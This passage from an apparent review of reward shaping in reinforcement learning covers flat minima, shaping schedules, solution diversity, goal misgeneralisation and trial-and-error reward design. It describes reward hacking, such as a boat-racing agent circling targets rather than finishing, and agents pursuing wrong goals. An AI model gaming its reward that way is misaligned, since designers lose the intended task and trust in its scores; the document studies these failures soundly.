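Park and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the policy network's loss varies with its weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss towards a minimum. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Studies of neural networks have linked flat minima to better performance on new data.

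The reasoning is that new data shift the loss surface slightly. Suppose the loss is $50x^2$ near a sharp minimum and $0.5x^2$ near a flat one, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum. If new data move both minima by 0.1, the loss at the old weights rises to 0.5 in the sharp case but only 0.005 in the flat one. Similarly, a policy in a flat minimum might lose less performance when its environment changes.

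To measure this, Park and colleagues calculated sharpness at the end of training:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le 0.02} L(\theta + \epsilon) - L(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the policy loss, $\theta$ the trained weights, and $\epsilon$ a small change to them. Lower values mean a flatter minimum. They report that the best sparse-to-dense agents also had the flattest minima, but their numbers barely support this.

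| Schedule | LunarLander sharpness | UR5 sharpness | UR5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8.97 ± 2.83 | 0.09 ± 0.52 | 0 |
| Dense | 8.71 ± 4.43 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 64.2 |
| Sparse to dense, early | 27.06 ± 36.31 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 65.5 |
| Sparse to dense, middle | 1,231.93 ± 2,424.61 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 65.7 |
| Sparse to dense, late | 7.46 ± 3.37 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 94.2 |

On LunarLander, the late switch's sharpness of 7.46 overlaps with the values for the constant rewards. The early and middle switches, which used the same kind of schedule, produced the highest sharpness on the task. On the UR5 arm, the sparse-reward agents had the flattest minimum but never succeeded. The three dense-to-sparse schedules also scored zero, and their sharpness, from 0.47 to 0.56, was lower than that of every successful schedule.

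Park and colleagues suggest that the sparse-reward agents had stopped learning because they received hardly any useful updates, which could make their sharpness artificially low. This is plausible, but it means low sharpness can indicate a failed agent as easily as a robust one.

The measurements may also be flawed. Sharpness as defined can't be negative, because leaving the weights unchanged is one of the options. But an average of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.52 over a handful of runs requires some negative values. Park and colleagues used the loss gradient to estimate the worst change to the weights, and the change they estimated may sometimes have lowered the loss.

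A difference in sharpness between sparse and dense rewards may also partly reflect the size of the rewards. SAC's policy loss includes the agent's value estimates and a bonus for varied actions. Doubling both the rewards and this bonus would double the loss, and therefore its sharpness, without changing the best policy.

In their earlier paper, Park and colleagues also measured the average depth of local minima at five points after the switch. On the UR5 arm, the sparse-to-dense agents had the deepest minima at the first four points and the shallowest at the last. On LunarLander and CartPole-Reacher, they had the shallowest from the second point onwards. This is better evidence that the schedule smooths the loss, although the pattern was not consistent from the start.

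Neither measure was linked to a test of robustness. The reported sharpness values come from LunarLander, CartPole-Reacher and the UR5 arm, while the tests with new textures and goals used the Doom task and the cross maze. Showing that flatness predicts robustness would require measuring both in the same agents, ideally ones with similar training scores.

### Starting dense and fading the guidance out

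The opposite order also makes sense because *AtomicRL* found that guidance helped most while the policy was weak. Bahrpeyma describes annealing schedules, which gradually reduce the weight of auxiliary rewards so that the task's own reward matters more as the agent improves.

The benefit of fading out a shaping reward during training depends on the kind of shaping. If a reward based on distance to the goal makes a dead end attractive, fading it out restores the task's original objective. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so fading it out can only affect how the agent learns.

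Fading can even introduce a small error. If the designer multiplies each shaping reward by a falling weight, the potentials no longer cancel exactly. Bahrpeyma explains that the weight must be part of the potential. A step then earns

$$\gamma\, w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight at step $k$. The error is tiny if the fade is slow. With a gamma of 0.99 and a weight that falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a million steps, it is at most about 0.0001 times the largest potential per episode. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids the error entirely, provided that terminal states have a potential of zero.

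Removing shaping too early is a bigger risk. In the five-cell corridor with perfect potentials, a shaped agent's estimates are 0 for stepping forward and negative for stepping back. Once shaping stops, stepping back no longer brings a penalty, so its estimates for stepping back rise towards 0. The agent then gradually loses its preference for going forward unless it reaches the goal regularly enough to learn that forward steps are worth more.

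This may be what happened on the UR5 arm, where every dense-to-sparse schedule scored zero. Park and colleagues removed the dense reward after 1,000 to 3,000 of 25,000 episodes, probably before the agents could succeed without it. Even agents that kept it throughout scored only 64. The result is good evidence against switching early, but it provides little evidence about fading out the dense reward once an agent is competent.

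A schedule can instead respond to the agent's progress. Bahrpeyma describes Reward Training Wheels, in which a teacher program adjusts the auxiliary rewards to the learner's ability. It improved on hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle. However, none of the 21 entries for adaptive shaping methods that Bahrpeyma counted both chose its shaping by measured performance and guaranteed that shaping would leave the optimal policies exactly unchanged.

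Neither starting training with a shaping bonus nor adding one later ensures a robust policy. Suppose the bonus draws an agent to the route beside the pit, which is dangerous when the floor is wet. If the bonus comes late in training, it can pull the agent away from a safe route it had already found. If it comes early and then fades, the agent has no reason to leave the route beside the pit, because both routes earn the same success reward on the dry floor.

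## Do shaped rewards lead agents to fewer kinds of solution?

A shaping bonus beside the pit could lead every training run to the same route, while a success-only reward would leave the choice of route to chance. This fits Bates and colleagues' argument that sparse rewards leave more solutions open. Having more solutions open helps an agent cope with change only if that agent can use more than one of them.

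### Three kinds of variety

A single agent can vary its behaviour from one episode to the next. The usual measure is the entropy of its choice of action in a state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a\mid s)$$

Action entropy is 0 bits if the agent always takes the same action and 1 bit if it chooses evenly between two. An agent that moves randomly from side to side along one route has high action entropy but only one solution, so the entropy of its routes can be more informative.

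Agents trained on the same reward with different seeds can also settle on different solutions. An experimenter can group the agents by solution and apply the same formula to the share in each group. The grouping is the hard part because the possible solutions aren't always known. The room with the pit has two obvious routes, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a robot can walk.

A designer can also deliberately train a set of policies to differ. Paolo describes quality-diversity methods, which are evolutionary algorithms that search for policies with behaviours as different as possible while also improving their performance. One measure of such a set is its coverage, the share of possible behaviours that at least one policy displays. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI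 Coordination*, calculated for groups of $N$ agents in a cooking game:

$$\text{JSD} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[H(\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid s)) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H(\pi_j(\cdot\mid s))\right]$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the agents' action probabilities. The first term measures the variety of the whole group's actions, and the second removes the randomness within each agent. If 11 agents always turn towards the safe route at a fork and 9 always turn towards the pit, the divergence is 0.99 bits. If all 20 agents instead choose the safe route 55% of the time, $\bar{\pi}$ is the same but the divergence is 0.

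### Twenty runs with each reward

Suppose a designer trains 20 agents with a shaped reward in the room with the pit, and they all take the same route. Another 20 train with the success-only reward, and 11 of them take the safe route while 9 walk beside the pit. As before, each agent knows only its own route. The table shows their average success rates.

| Agents | Route entropy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Dry floor, safe route blocked |
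|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, 11 safe and 9 pit-side | 0.99 bits | 100% | 88% | 45% |
| Shaped reward, all safe | 0 bits | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shaped reward, all pit-side | 0 bits | 100% | 73% | 100% |

The 88% is an average over two kinds of agent, and an agent picked at random from the 20 has a 45% chance of being the fragile kind. Variety across seeds does not make any single agent robust, but it could protect a fleet, since nine of the 20 agents would still reach the goal if something blocked the safe route.

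Small experiments can easily miss this variety. If a training method produces the two routes in a 55:45 ratio, three runs will all take the same route 26% of the time, and five runs will do so 7% of the time. Even 20 runs that all reach the same solution do not rule out a second one, because a method that produces the second solution in 14% of runs would yield 20 runs without it about 5% of the time.

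### Do denser rewards reduce variety?

There is little direct evidence on this. A good test would be to train many agents on sparse and dense versions of the same task until they succeeded equally often, then count the kinds of solution they found. Each experiment below lacks part of this comparison.

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, all five reward-free agents learned to move a block from one bin to another, but they used different methods. One agent pushed the block against the wall and flicked it across, another lifted it and set it down gently, and a third chose between these methods according to where the block started. This fits the idea that less guidance allows more kinds of solution. However, the study's dense-reward agents rarely reached the goal, so the variety of their solutions could not be compared.

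Dense rewards can also produce varied solutions. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses, rewarding them at every step, mainly for forward speed. The humanoid's solutions varied considerably between random seeds. Some differences came with slower learning or worse final performance, but others did not, which suggests that the agents had found alternative solutions. Solutions varied much less for a simpler two-legged body and a four-legged one under similar rewards, so the variety also depended on the body.

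Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative differences between evolutionary strategies and reinforcement learning methods*, trained agents to walk with and without a bonus for staying upright, in ten runs per condition. On two of three tasks, agents trained with an evolutionary algorithm called OpenAI-ES walked without the bonus but stood still with it, since they could collect it just by standing. With SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the average distance on these two tasks was similar either way, but distances varied less between runs with the bonus. Shaping can therefore make runs more alike, sometimes by leading agents to a bad solution. But Milano and Nolfi measured distance, and two agents that travel equally far may walk differently.

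Less variation between runs can also mean that training is more reliable. *MDP Playground* (2019) reports that denser rewards made learning with DQN smoother and more consistent across runs, which could happen whether the agents ended up with one solution or several. Sparse rewards don't guarantee variety either. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) describes a collapse in the diversity of reasoning when language models learn from automatically checked answers.

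*Evolving Strategies for Competitive Multi-Agent Search* (2023) found more varied strategies in sparse environments than in dense ones, but the sparsity came from the environments, not from the absence of a shaping reward. Some of this variety was in parts of the strategies that agents never used, where random changes built up because they did not affect performance. These differences could matter in a new environment, but evolution had not selected them to work there.

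### Trying another solution

Variety helps when an agent can try another solution after the first one fails. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, developed a method for this called SMERL. A policy network receives a label $z$ along with its observations, and each label gives a different policy. A second network tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns extra reward for making this easy:

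$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon]\,\big(\log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the second network assigns to the correct label, and $p(z)$ is the probability of guessing the label without seeing the state. With five equally likely labels, the bonus is $\alpha \log 5$, or about $1.61\alpha$, if the state identifies the label with certainty, and 0 if it gives no information about the label. The agent receives the bonus only if its return $R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best known return $R^*$, so it has to solve the task before it is rewarded for being different. SMERL is thus a case where an added reward increases variety.

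Kumar and colleagues trained three simulated robots under normal conditions, then tested them with an obstacle in the way, a brief force on a joint or a temporary motor failure. Each of the five policies ran for one trial episode. The policy with the highest return was then scored on five new episodes, so that one lucky trial could not inflate the result. Averaged over three seeds, SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary SAC in every type of test. It also generally did better than SAC with five policies trained without a reward for differing, so its advantage did not come only from having several policies.

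The following table gives the returns of five SMERL policies when a force pushed on one of the robots. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

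Policy 5 was the best in training but the second worst at a force of 300. Policy 3 was the worst in training but the best at 500, where it scored −284 against an average of −709. At 900 all five did badly, so being able to choose among them helped little. Chance probably affects these figures, since policy 3 scored better at 500 than at 300.

The trial episodes make this test easier than testing a single fixed policy. The network stays frozen, but the agent may fail several times before it finds a policy that works, which is unacceptable if a failure destroys the robot. SMERL also outperformed SAC when the disturbances were small, so some of its advantage may not come from robustness.

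Kumar and colleagues prove that, with enough labels and a finite set of states and actions, SMERL's underlying objective yields the best set of policies for changes that meet two conditions. The best policy for the changed environment must have been within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in training, and it must produce the same trajectories in both environments. The wet floor meets both conditions, because the safe route was already optimal and water beside the pit doesn't affect it. Blocking one of the routes also meets them, but making the floor slippery everywhere does not, because that disturbs every route.

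### Randomness within one policy

A single policy can use several solutions by choosing between them at random. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning encourages this by adding the entropy of the agent's actions to its objective:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right]$$

SAC is a widely used algorithm of this type, and a larger $\alpha$ makes its policies more random. In the room with the pit, an agent that takes each route half the time succeeds in 86% of episodes on the wet floor and in 50% if a barrier blocks one of the routes.

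Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into a proof. They first consider an adversary that changes the rewards after seeing the policy. In a simplified case, both routes are worth 1, and the adversary can lower their rewards by $l_1$ and $l_2$ as long as

$$e^{l_1} + e^{l_2} \le 2$$

Negative values raise a reward. If the agent always takes the first route, the adversary can raise the other route's reward and lower the first's by almost 0.69, which leaves the agent with about 0.31. If the agent takes each route half the time, any cut to one route requires at least as large an increase in the other, so the agent's expected reward stays at 1 or more. The agent's worst-case reward equals the average reward plus the entropy (in natural units) minus 0.69, so maximising it is the same as maximising the objective above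 with $\alpha = 1$.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that maximum-entropy learning can solve the worst-case problem for any set of rewards if the designer trains the agent on the right reward. But constructing that reward requires knowing the solution in advance.

The result for changes in dynamics needs more assumptions. The agent has to train on a "pessimistic" version of the reward:

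$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{T}\log r + H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and the second term is the randomness of the next state. The agent's maximum-entropy score on this reward gives a lower bound on its return under the original reward in every environment within a certain distance of the training one. When the actions are discrete, that distance is at least as large as the policy's expected action entropy over an episode, so more random policies have a guarantee that covers larger changes.

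The original reward must be positive at every step because the formula takes its logarithm, so the designer would have to add a small constant to a success-only reward. The designer must also know the dynamics to calculate the second term, unless every state is equally random. The distance becomes infinite if a transition the agent relied on becomes impossible, so the proof does not cover an impassable barrier. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set of changes differs from those usually studied, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to the usual ones.

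The experiments still showed robustness to new obstacles. In a pushing task, the maximum-entropy policy often steered a puck around an obstacle that was absent in training, while a standard policy almost always hit it. In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole that the researchers moved in the worst way they could find. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly, but only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 or 2 centimetres. Neither worked with larger shifts.

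The best evidence comes from varying only $\alpha$. All the agents did well on the undisturbed pushing task, but when the puck moved partway through an episode, only those trained with the largest $\alpha$ could handle big shifts. Differences in training performance are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Shaping can reduce this protection by favouring one solution over another. A trained maximum-entropy policy chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the option's value. If both routes past the pit have the same value, the agent takes each half the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 on the pit-side route makes the agent choose it 88% of the time, which lowers its success rate on the wet floor from 86% to 76%. Potential-based shaping can also reward the agent more often, but it favours neither route, so it would leave the split at 50:50.

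### Using different shaping rewards to create variety

A single bonus may steer all agents towards the same solution, but varying the bonus between agents can lead them to different ones. Agents that train together often develop conventions, such as always passing on the left, that fail with unfamiliar partners. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) used different bonuses to prepare agents for such partners, a problem called zero-shot coordination.

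The experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Besides the reward for deliveries, agents could earn shaping rewards for six things, including picking up a dish and standing near a pot, each with a weight from 0 to 10. Powell and colleagues chose ten sets of weights. For each set, they trained a group of agents and one additional agent that learned to play well with the whole group. In the test, the ten additional agents voted on every action, and their partners were agents trained with randomly chosen shaping weights. The table shows the average sparse reward on three kitchen layouts and the average standard deviation of the weights.

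| Training | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S | Spread of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 | – |
| Ten agents, standard weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 | – |
| Ten agents, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 | 3.24 |
| Ten agents, weights from a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 | 3.06 |
| Ten agents, evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 | 2.95 |
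| Ten agents, weights predicted to score well | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 | 2.29 |

Voting alone raised the score by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3. Varying the weights added more, and the best method on each layout scored 64% to 119% higher than ten agents with standard weights. However, the least varied set of weights did best on two of the three layouts. Random weights, which had the widest spread, were the weakest of the four selection methods on two layouts. Powell and colleagues conclude that diversity is useful, but the agents also have to be good at the game.

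The design somewhat favours varied shaping, because the test partners had also learned from varied shaping rewards. It included no group trained only on the sparse reward, so the results do not show whether ten sparse-reward agents would have been less varied than ten shaped ones.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar technique, giving each agent its own random rewards for events such as picking up a plate. More generally, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training on a distribution of rewards instead of adding a diversity bonus to a single reward. Both approaches need rewards that favour different behaviours, which several potential-based rewards would not do.

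### Varying the environment instead

Varied training conditions can make an agent robust even if it learns only one solution. If the floor were wet in half the training episodes, the pit-side route would succeed 86% of the time and the safe route 100%, so the safe route would have the higher average reward when only success is rewarded. If it were wet in one episode out of ten, the gap in success rates would be less than 3 percentage points, and a modest shaping bonus beside the pit could outweigh it.

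Heess and colleagues tested this idea by training two-legged and four-legged bodies either on flat ground or on courses with hurdles. They then changed the friction, the slope, the surface or the strength of the body's actuators. The bodies trained on hurdles did notably better in some of these tests, although none of the changes involved hurdles. The comparison used representative policies, so it shows a trend but not how much the results vary between seeds. The reward was dense in both cases, so reward density cannot explain the difference.

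Training in varied environments may also prepare agents for new partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), agents that practised only with copies of themselves, but in many layouts, learned to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people, in new layouts.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in a game where two agents must meet at the same goal, agents trained this way coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a variety of partners. To provide that variety, the researchers trained six partners across many environments and saved copies from early, middle and late in training.

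When 73 people played Overcooked with each type of agent, the agents trained with both kinds of variety had the highest average score. These agents had also learned to predict the next state of the game. Versions trained without this prediction task did worse when paired with agents from other training runs, so variety explains only part of the result.

Their training partners were also less diverse than those from CoMeDi, a method that explicitly trains partners to differ. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between partners was 0.30, compared with 0.43 for CoMeDi. CoMeDi's final agents still scored lower with people. Its partners had all trained in a single kitchen, so they could differ a lot without preparing an agent for as many situations.

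## Can a shaped reward teach an agent the wrong goal?

A designer who rewards progress can accidentally make it more profitable to keep making progress than to finish. Take the five-cell corridor, where the agent starts in cell 0 and receives 1 for entering cell 4. The designer puts a checkpoint in cell 3 and adds 1 for every step towards it, but charges nothing for stepping back. With a gamma of 0.9, walking straight to the goal earns three bonuses and then the goal's reward:

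$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44$$

The agent could instead stop at the checkpoint and keep stepping back to cell 2 and returning. From the checkpoint, this is worth

$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} = 4.74$$

while entering the goal is worth only 1. The looping agent's return over the whole episode is 6.16, so an agent that learned perfectly would never finish. The goal would have to be worth more than 4.74 to change this, or about 50 if gamma were 0.99.

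A penalty of 1 for each step back would remove the gain, because the total reward for a round trip would then be −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. Potential-based shaping includes such a penalty because it subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves that state.

Klassen gives a version without discounting. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and back then earns a net 1, so the agent always gains by postponing the goal, however large the reward for reaching it. With potentials instead of the one-sided bonus, the same round trip earns −2, as it would without shaping.

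### Bicycles and boats

A shaped reward taught an agent the wrong goal in an early experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading away.

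OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through three targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, and on average it scored 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that made circling the optimal policy because the reward was not potential-based.

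Both are examples of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The failure is present during training, but detecting it requires a measure other than the reward, such as the number of finished races.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to detect because the agent does the task properly until conditions change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it can occur even if the reward is perfectly specified. They distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

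| Failure | Reward in training | Task score in training | Behaviour after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | Low | Probably still exploits the reward it learned from |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | High | Competent, but aimed at the wrong thing |
| Loss of capability | High | High | Gets stuck or acts aimlessly |

### Running past the coin

In their main experiment, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places they could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

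The reward in this experiment was sparse, so sparse rewards don't always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. If touching the coin and reaching the end wall always coincide, an agent rewarded only for success can't tell from the reward which one counts as success. A dense reward for approaching the coin would have had the same problem, since approaching the coin and moving right also coincided in training.

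PPO's policy and critic had learned different goals. The critic gave high values to the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, and its estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value being at the wall.

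Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. More varied training helped less in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the area where it could appear, but the agents kept relying on its usual location until that area was quite large.

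A designer could undo some of the benefit of varied training levels with a badly chosen bonus. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. If finding it earns a reward of 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses 0.01 per level on average. If the designer also adds 0.5 for reaching the corner, and finding the cheese ends the episode, the average loss falls to 0.005 (ignoring discounting), which halves the agent's incentive to learn to seek the cheese instead of the corner.

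### When a milestone becomes the goal

A reward for an intermediate step can make that step worth taking even when the task no longer requires it. In the five-by-five grid from the first section, the designer gave the agent 0.2 for passing the gap in the wall and 1 for reaching the goal. Now move the goal to the top of the near side, where the dead end was. The direct route takes five steps and returns $0.9^4$, or 0.656. A detour into the gap and back takes seven steps and returns

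$$0.2 \times 0.9^3 + 0.9^6 = 0.677$$

The milestone reward therefore favours the detour, even if the designer retrains the agent with the goal in its new place. Without retraining, the agent might also head for the gap, but so might an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal, because every successful route in its training led through the gap.

In Keys and Chests, another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to pursue a milestone that had no reward of its own. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some got distracted by the pictures of keys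 in the inventory display and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to collect keys because keys were less sparse than the real objective. If so, a sparse reward could encourage this failure, since the agent comes across useful intermediate objects much more often than it succeeds. Rewarding each key might strengthen the habit, but their experiment did not test this.

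The evidence on agents rewarded for reaching milestones is mostly anecdotal. Co-Reyes and colleagues show sample episodes of agents that received a one-time bonus for picking up an item. One agent, which had to combine wood and metal into an axe, kept dropping the metal and picking it up until its 100 steps ran out. Another, in the hunting task, picked up the axe and stood still. A third agent, whose reward depended on its distance to the next subgoal, walked up to the axe and then to the deer without touching either.

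Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute these failures to bias in the shaped rewards. That is plausible for the third agent, but the first earned nothing for picking the metal up again, and the reward included a penalty of 100 for dropping an item. Its behaviour scored poorly even under the shaped reward, so it may not have finished learning. It is also unclear from these examples how common the failures were.

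### Finding the levels that separate two goals

Since a few unusual levels can teach an agent the right goal, a training method could search for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this by measuring the agent's regret on each level. For policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, this is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

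$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that always runs to the corner of a maze has low regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that selects high-regret levels will therefore keep presenting levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible can't lose much by pursuing a wrong goal on any mixture of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because a policy with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal on average if levels where the goals call for different behavior are rare enough.

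The experiments used three grid-world tasks that gave rewards only for reaching cheese or opening chests. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method tested worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced method, which also made small random edits to levels and was given the best possible return on each, worked on all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

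The best possible return is usually unknown in practice, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. With this estimate, the most advanced method did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. The agent rarely got a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the method overlooked the levels that mattered. Hard-to-find rewards can therefore weaken a defence against goal misgeneralisation.

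A faulty shaping reward would defeat the method in another way. The method calculates regret from whatever reward the designer supplies, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this reward is reliable on the levels that separate the goals. The agent looping at the checkpoint has zero regret because looping is the best policy under its reward.

Another approach lets the agent keep learning after the change. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that generalised to the right goal after it kept learning on the test levels without reward information. This could be useful, but it does not make a frozen policy more robust.

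### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Designers rarely derive a shaped reward from theory. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then studied how well trial and error works in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The sparse reward is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

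Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Nearly all (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

More than half of the final rewards (53%) favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for neither. These numbers rank the situations sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step, even though drinking was meant to be a step towards eating. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

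Some of these mistakes appeared only in certain layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were as far apart as possible. A designer who checked a reward only in the easy layout could approve it, then retrain the agent in a harder layout and find that it never leaves the water. The sparse reward avoids this problem because it is the task score.

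How well a reward worked also depended heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning under different discount factors and learning rates, and 107 rewards with four algorithms. They compared the rankings of the rewards using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Changing the settings gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the algorithm gave values between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward produced a total task score of about 232,000 over training with DDQN, a variant of DQN, but only 107 with A2C, a policy gradient method. With both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the sparse one.

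Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 whose results they could assess) overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. That figure needs some caution because it counts anyone who had tried another reward that beat their final choice by 20,000 points with at least one of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 training episodes, that is four more steps without hunger per episode, and a participant who tried four rewards had nine chances to meet the condition. The score also covers all of training, so it partly measures learning speed. The weak correlations are better evidence of overfitting, although they too come from a single task.

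If this sensitivity is common, comparing one shaped reward with one sparse reward reveals little about shaping in general. A researcher who spends weeks adjusting a shaped reward to suit PPO, then runs the sparse reward once with the same settings, has given the shaped agent an advantage unrelated to how often it receives rewards. A fair comparison would require tuning both agents equally and testing several shaped rewards and more than one algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn.

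### Adding what success leaves out

A success-only reward can also teach the wrong behaviour if the designer cares about more than success. In Co-Reyes and colleagues' scavenging task, the agent has to find food but loses reward if a predator catches it. Penalties for disruptive actions in network defence serve a similar purpose.

An added penalty can protect an agent from a danger it never meets in training. In the room with the pit, suppose the safe route takes ten steps and the pit-side route still takes eight. On the dry floor, the pit-side route earns a higher return under the success-only reward, 0.478 against 0.387. The agent never falls in training, so it cannot learn that the route is risky. A designer who knows that the floor may get wet could subtract 0.05 for each step beside the pit. If these are the third, fourth and fifth steps, the pit-side return drops to 0.369, and the agent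 learns the safe route. On the wet floor it then succeeds every time instead of 73% of the time.

Potential-based shaping could not achieve this, because it would keep the shorter route optimal. Its guarantee is useful only if the original reward already includes everything that matters.

The penalty also has to be the right size. If a barrier blocked the safe route and the designer retrained the agent, a penalty of 0.05 would still leave the pit-side route worth taking. A penalty of 0.25 would reduce that route's return to −0.07, so the agent would do better to stay where it was. In Booth and colleagues' terms, the penalty belongs in the definition of the task. A sparse-reward agent should therefore receive it too. Otherwise, any advantage of the shaped agent may come from the extra information about the pit.

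## What happened when the same agents were trained both ways?

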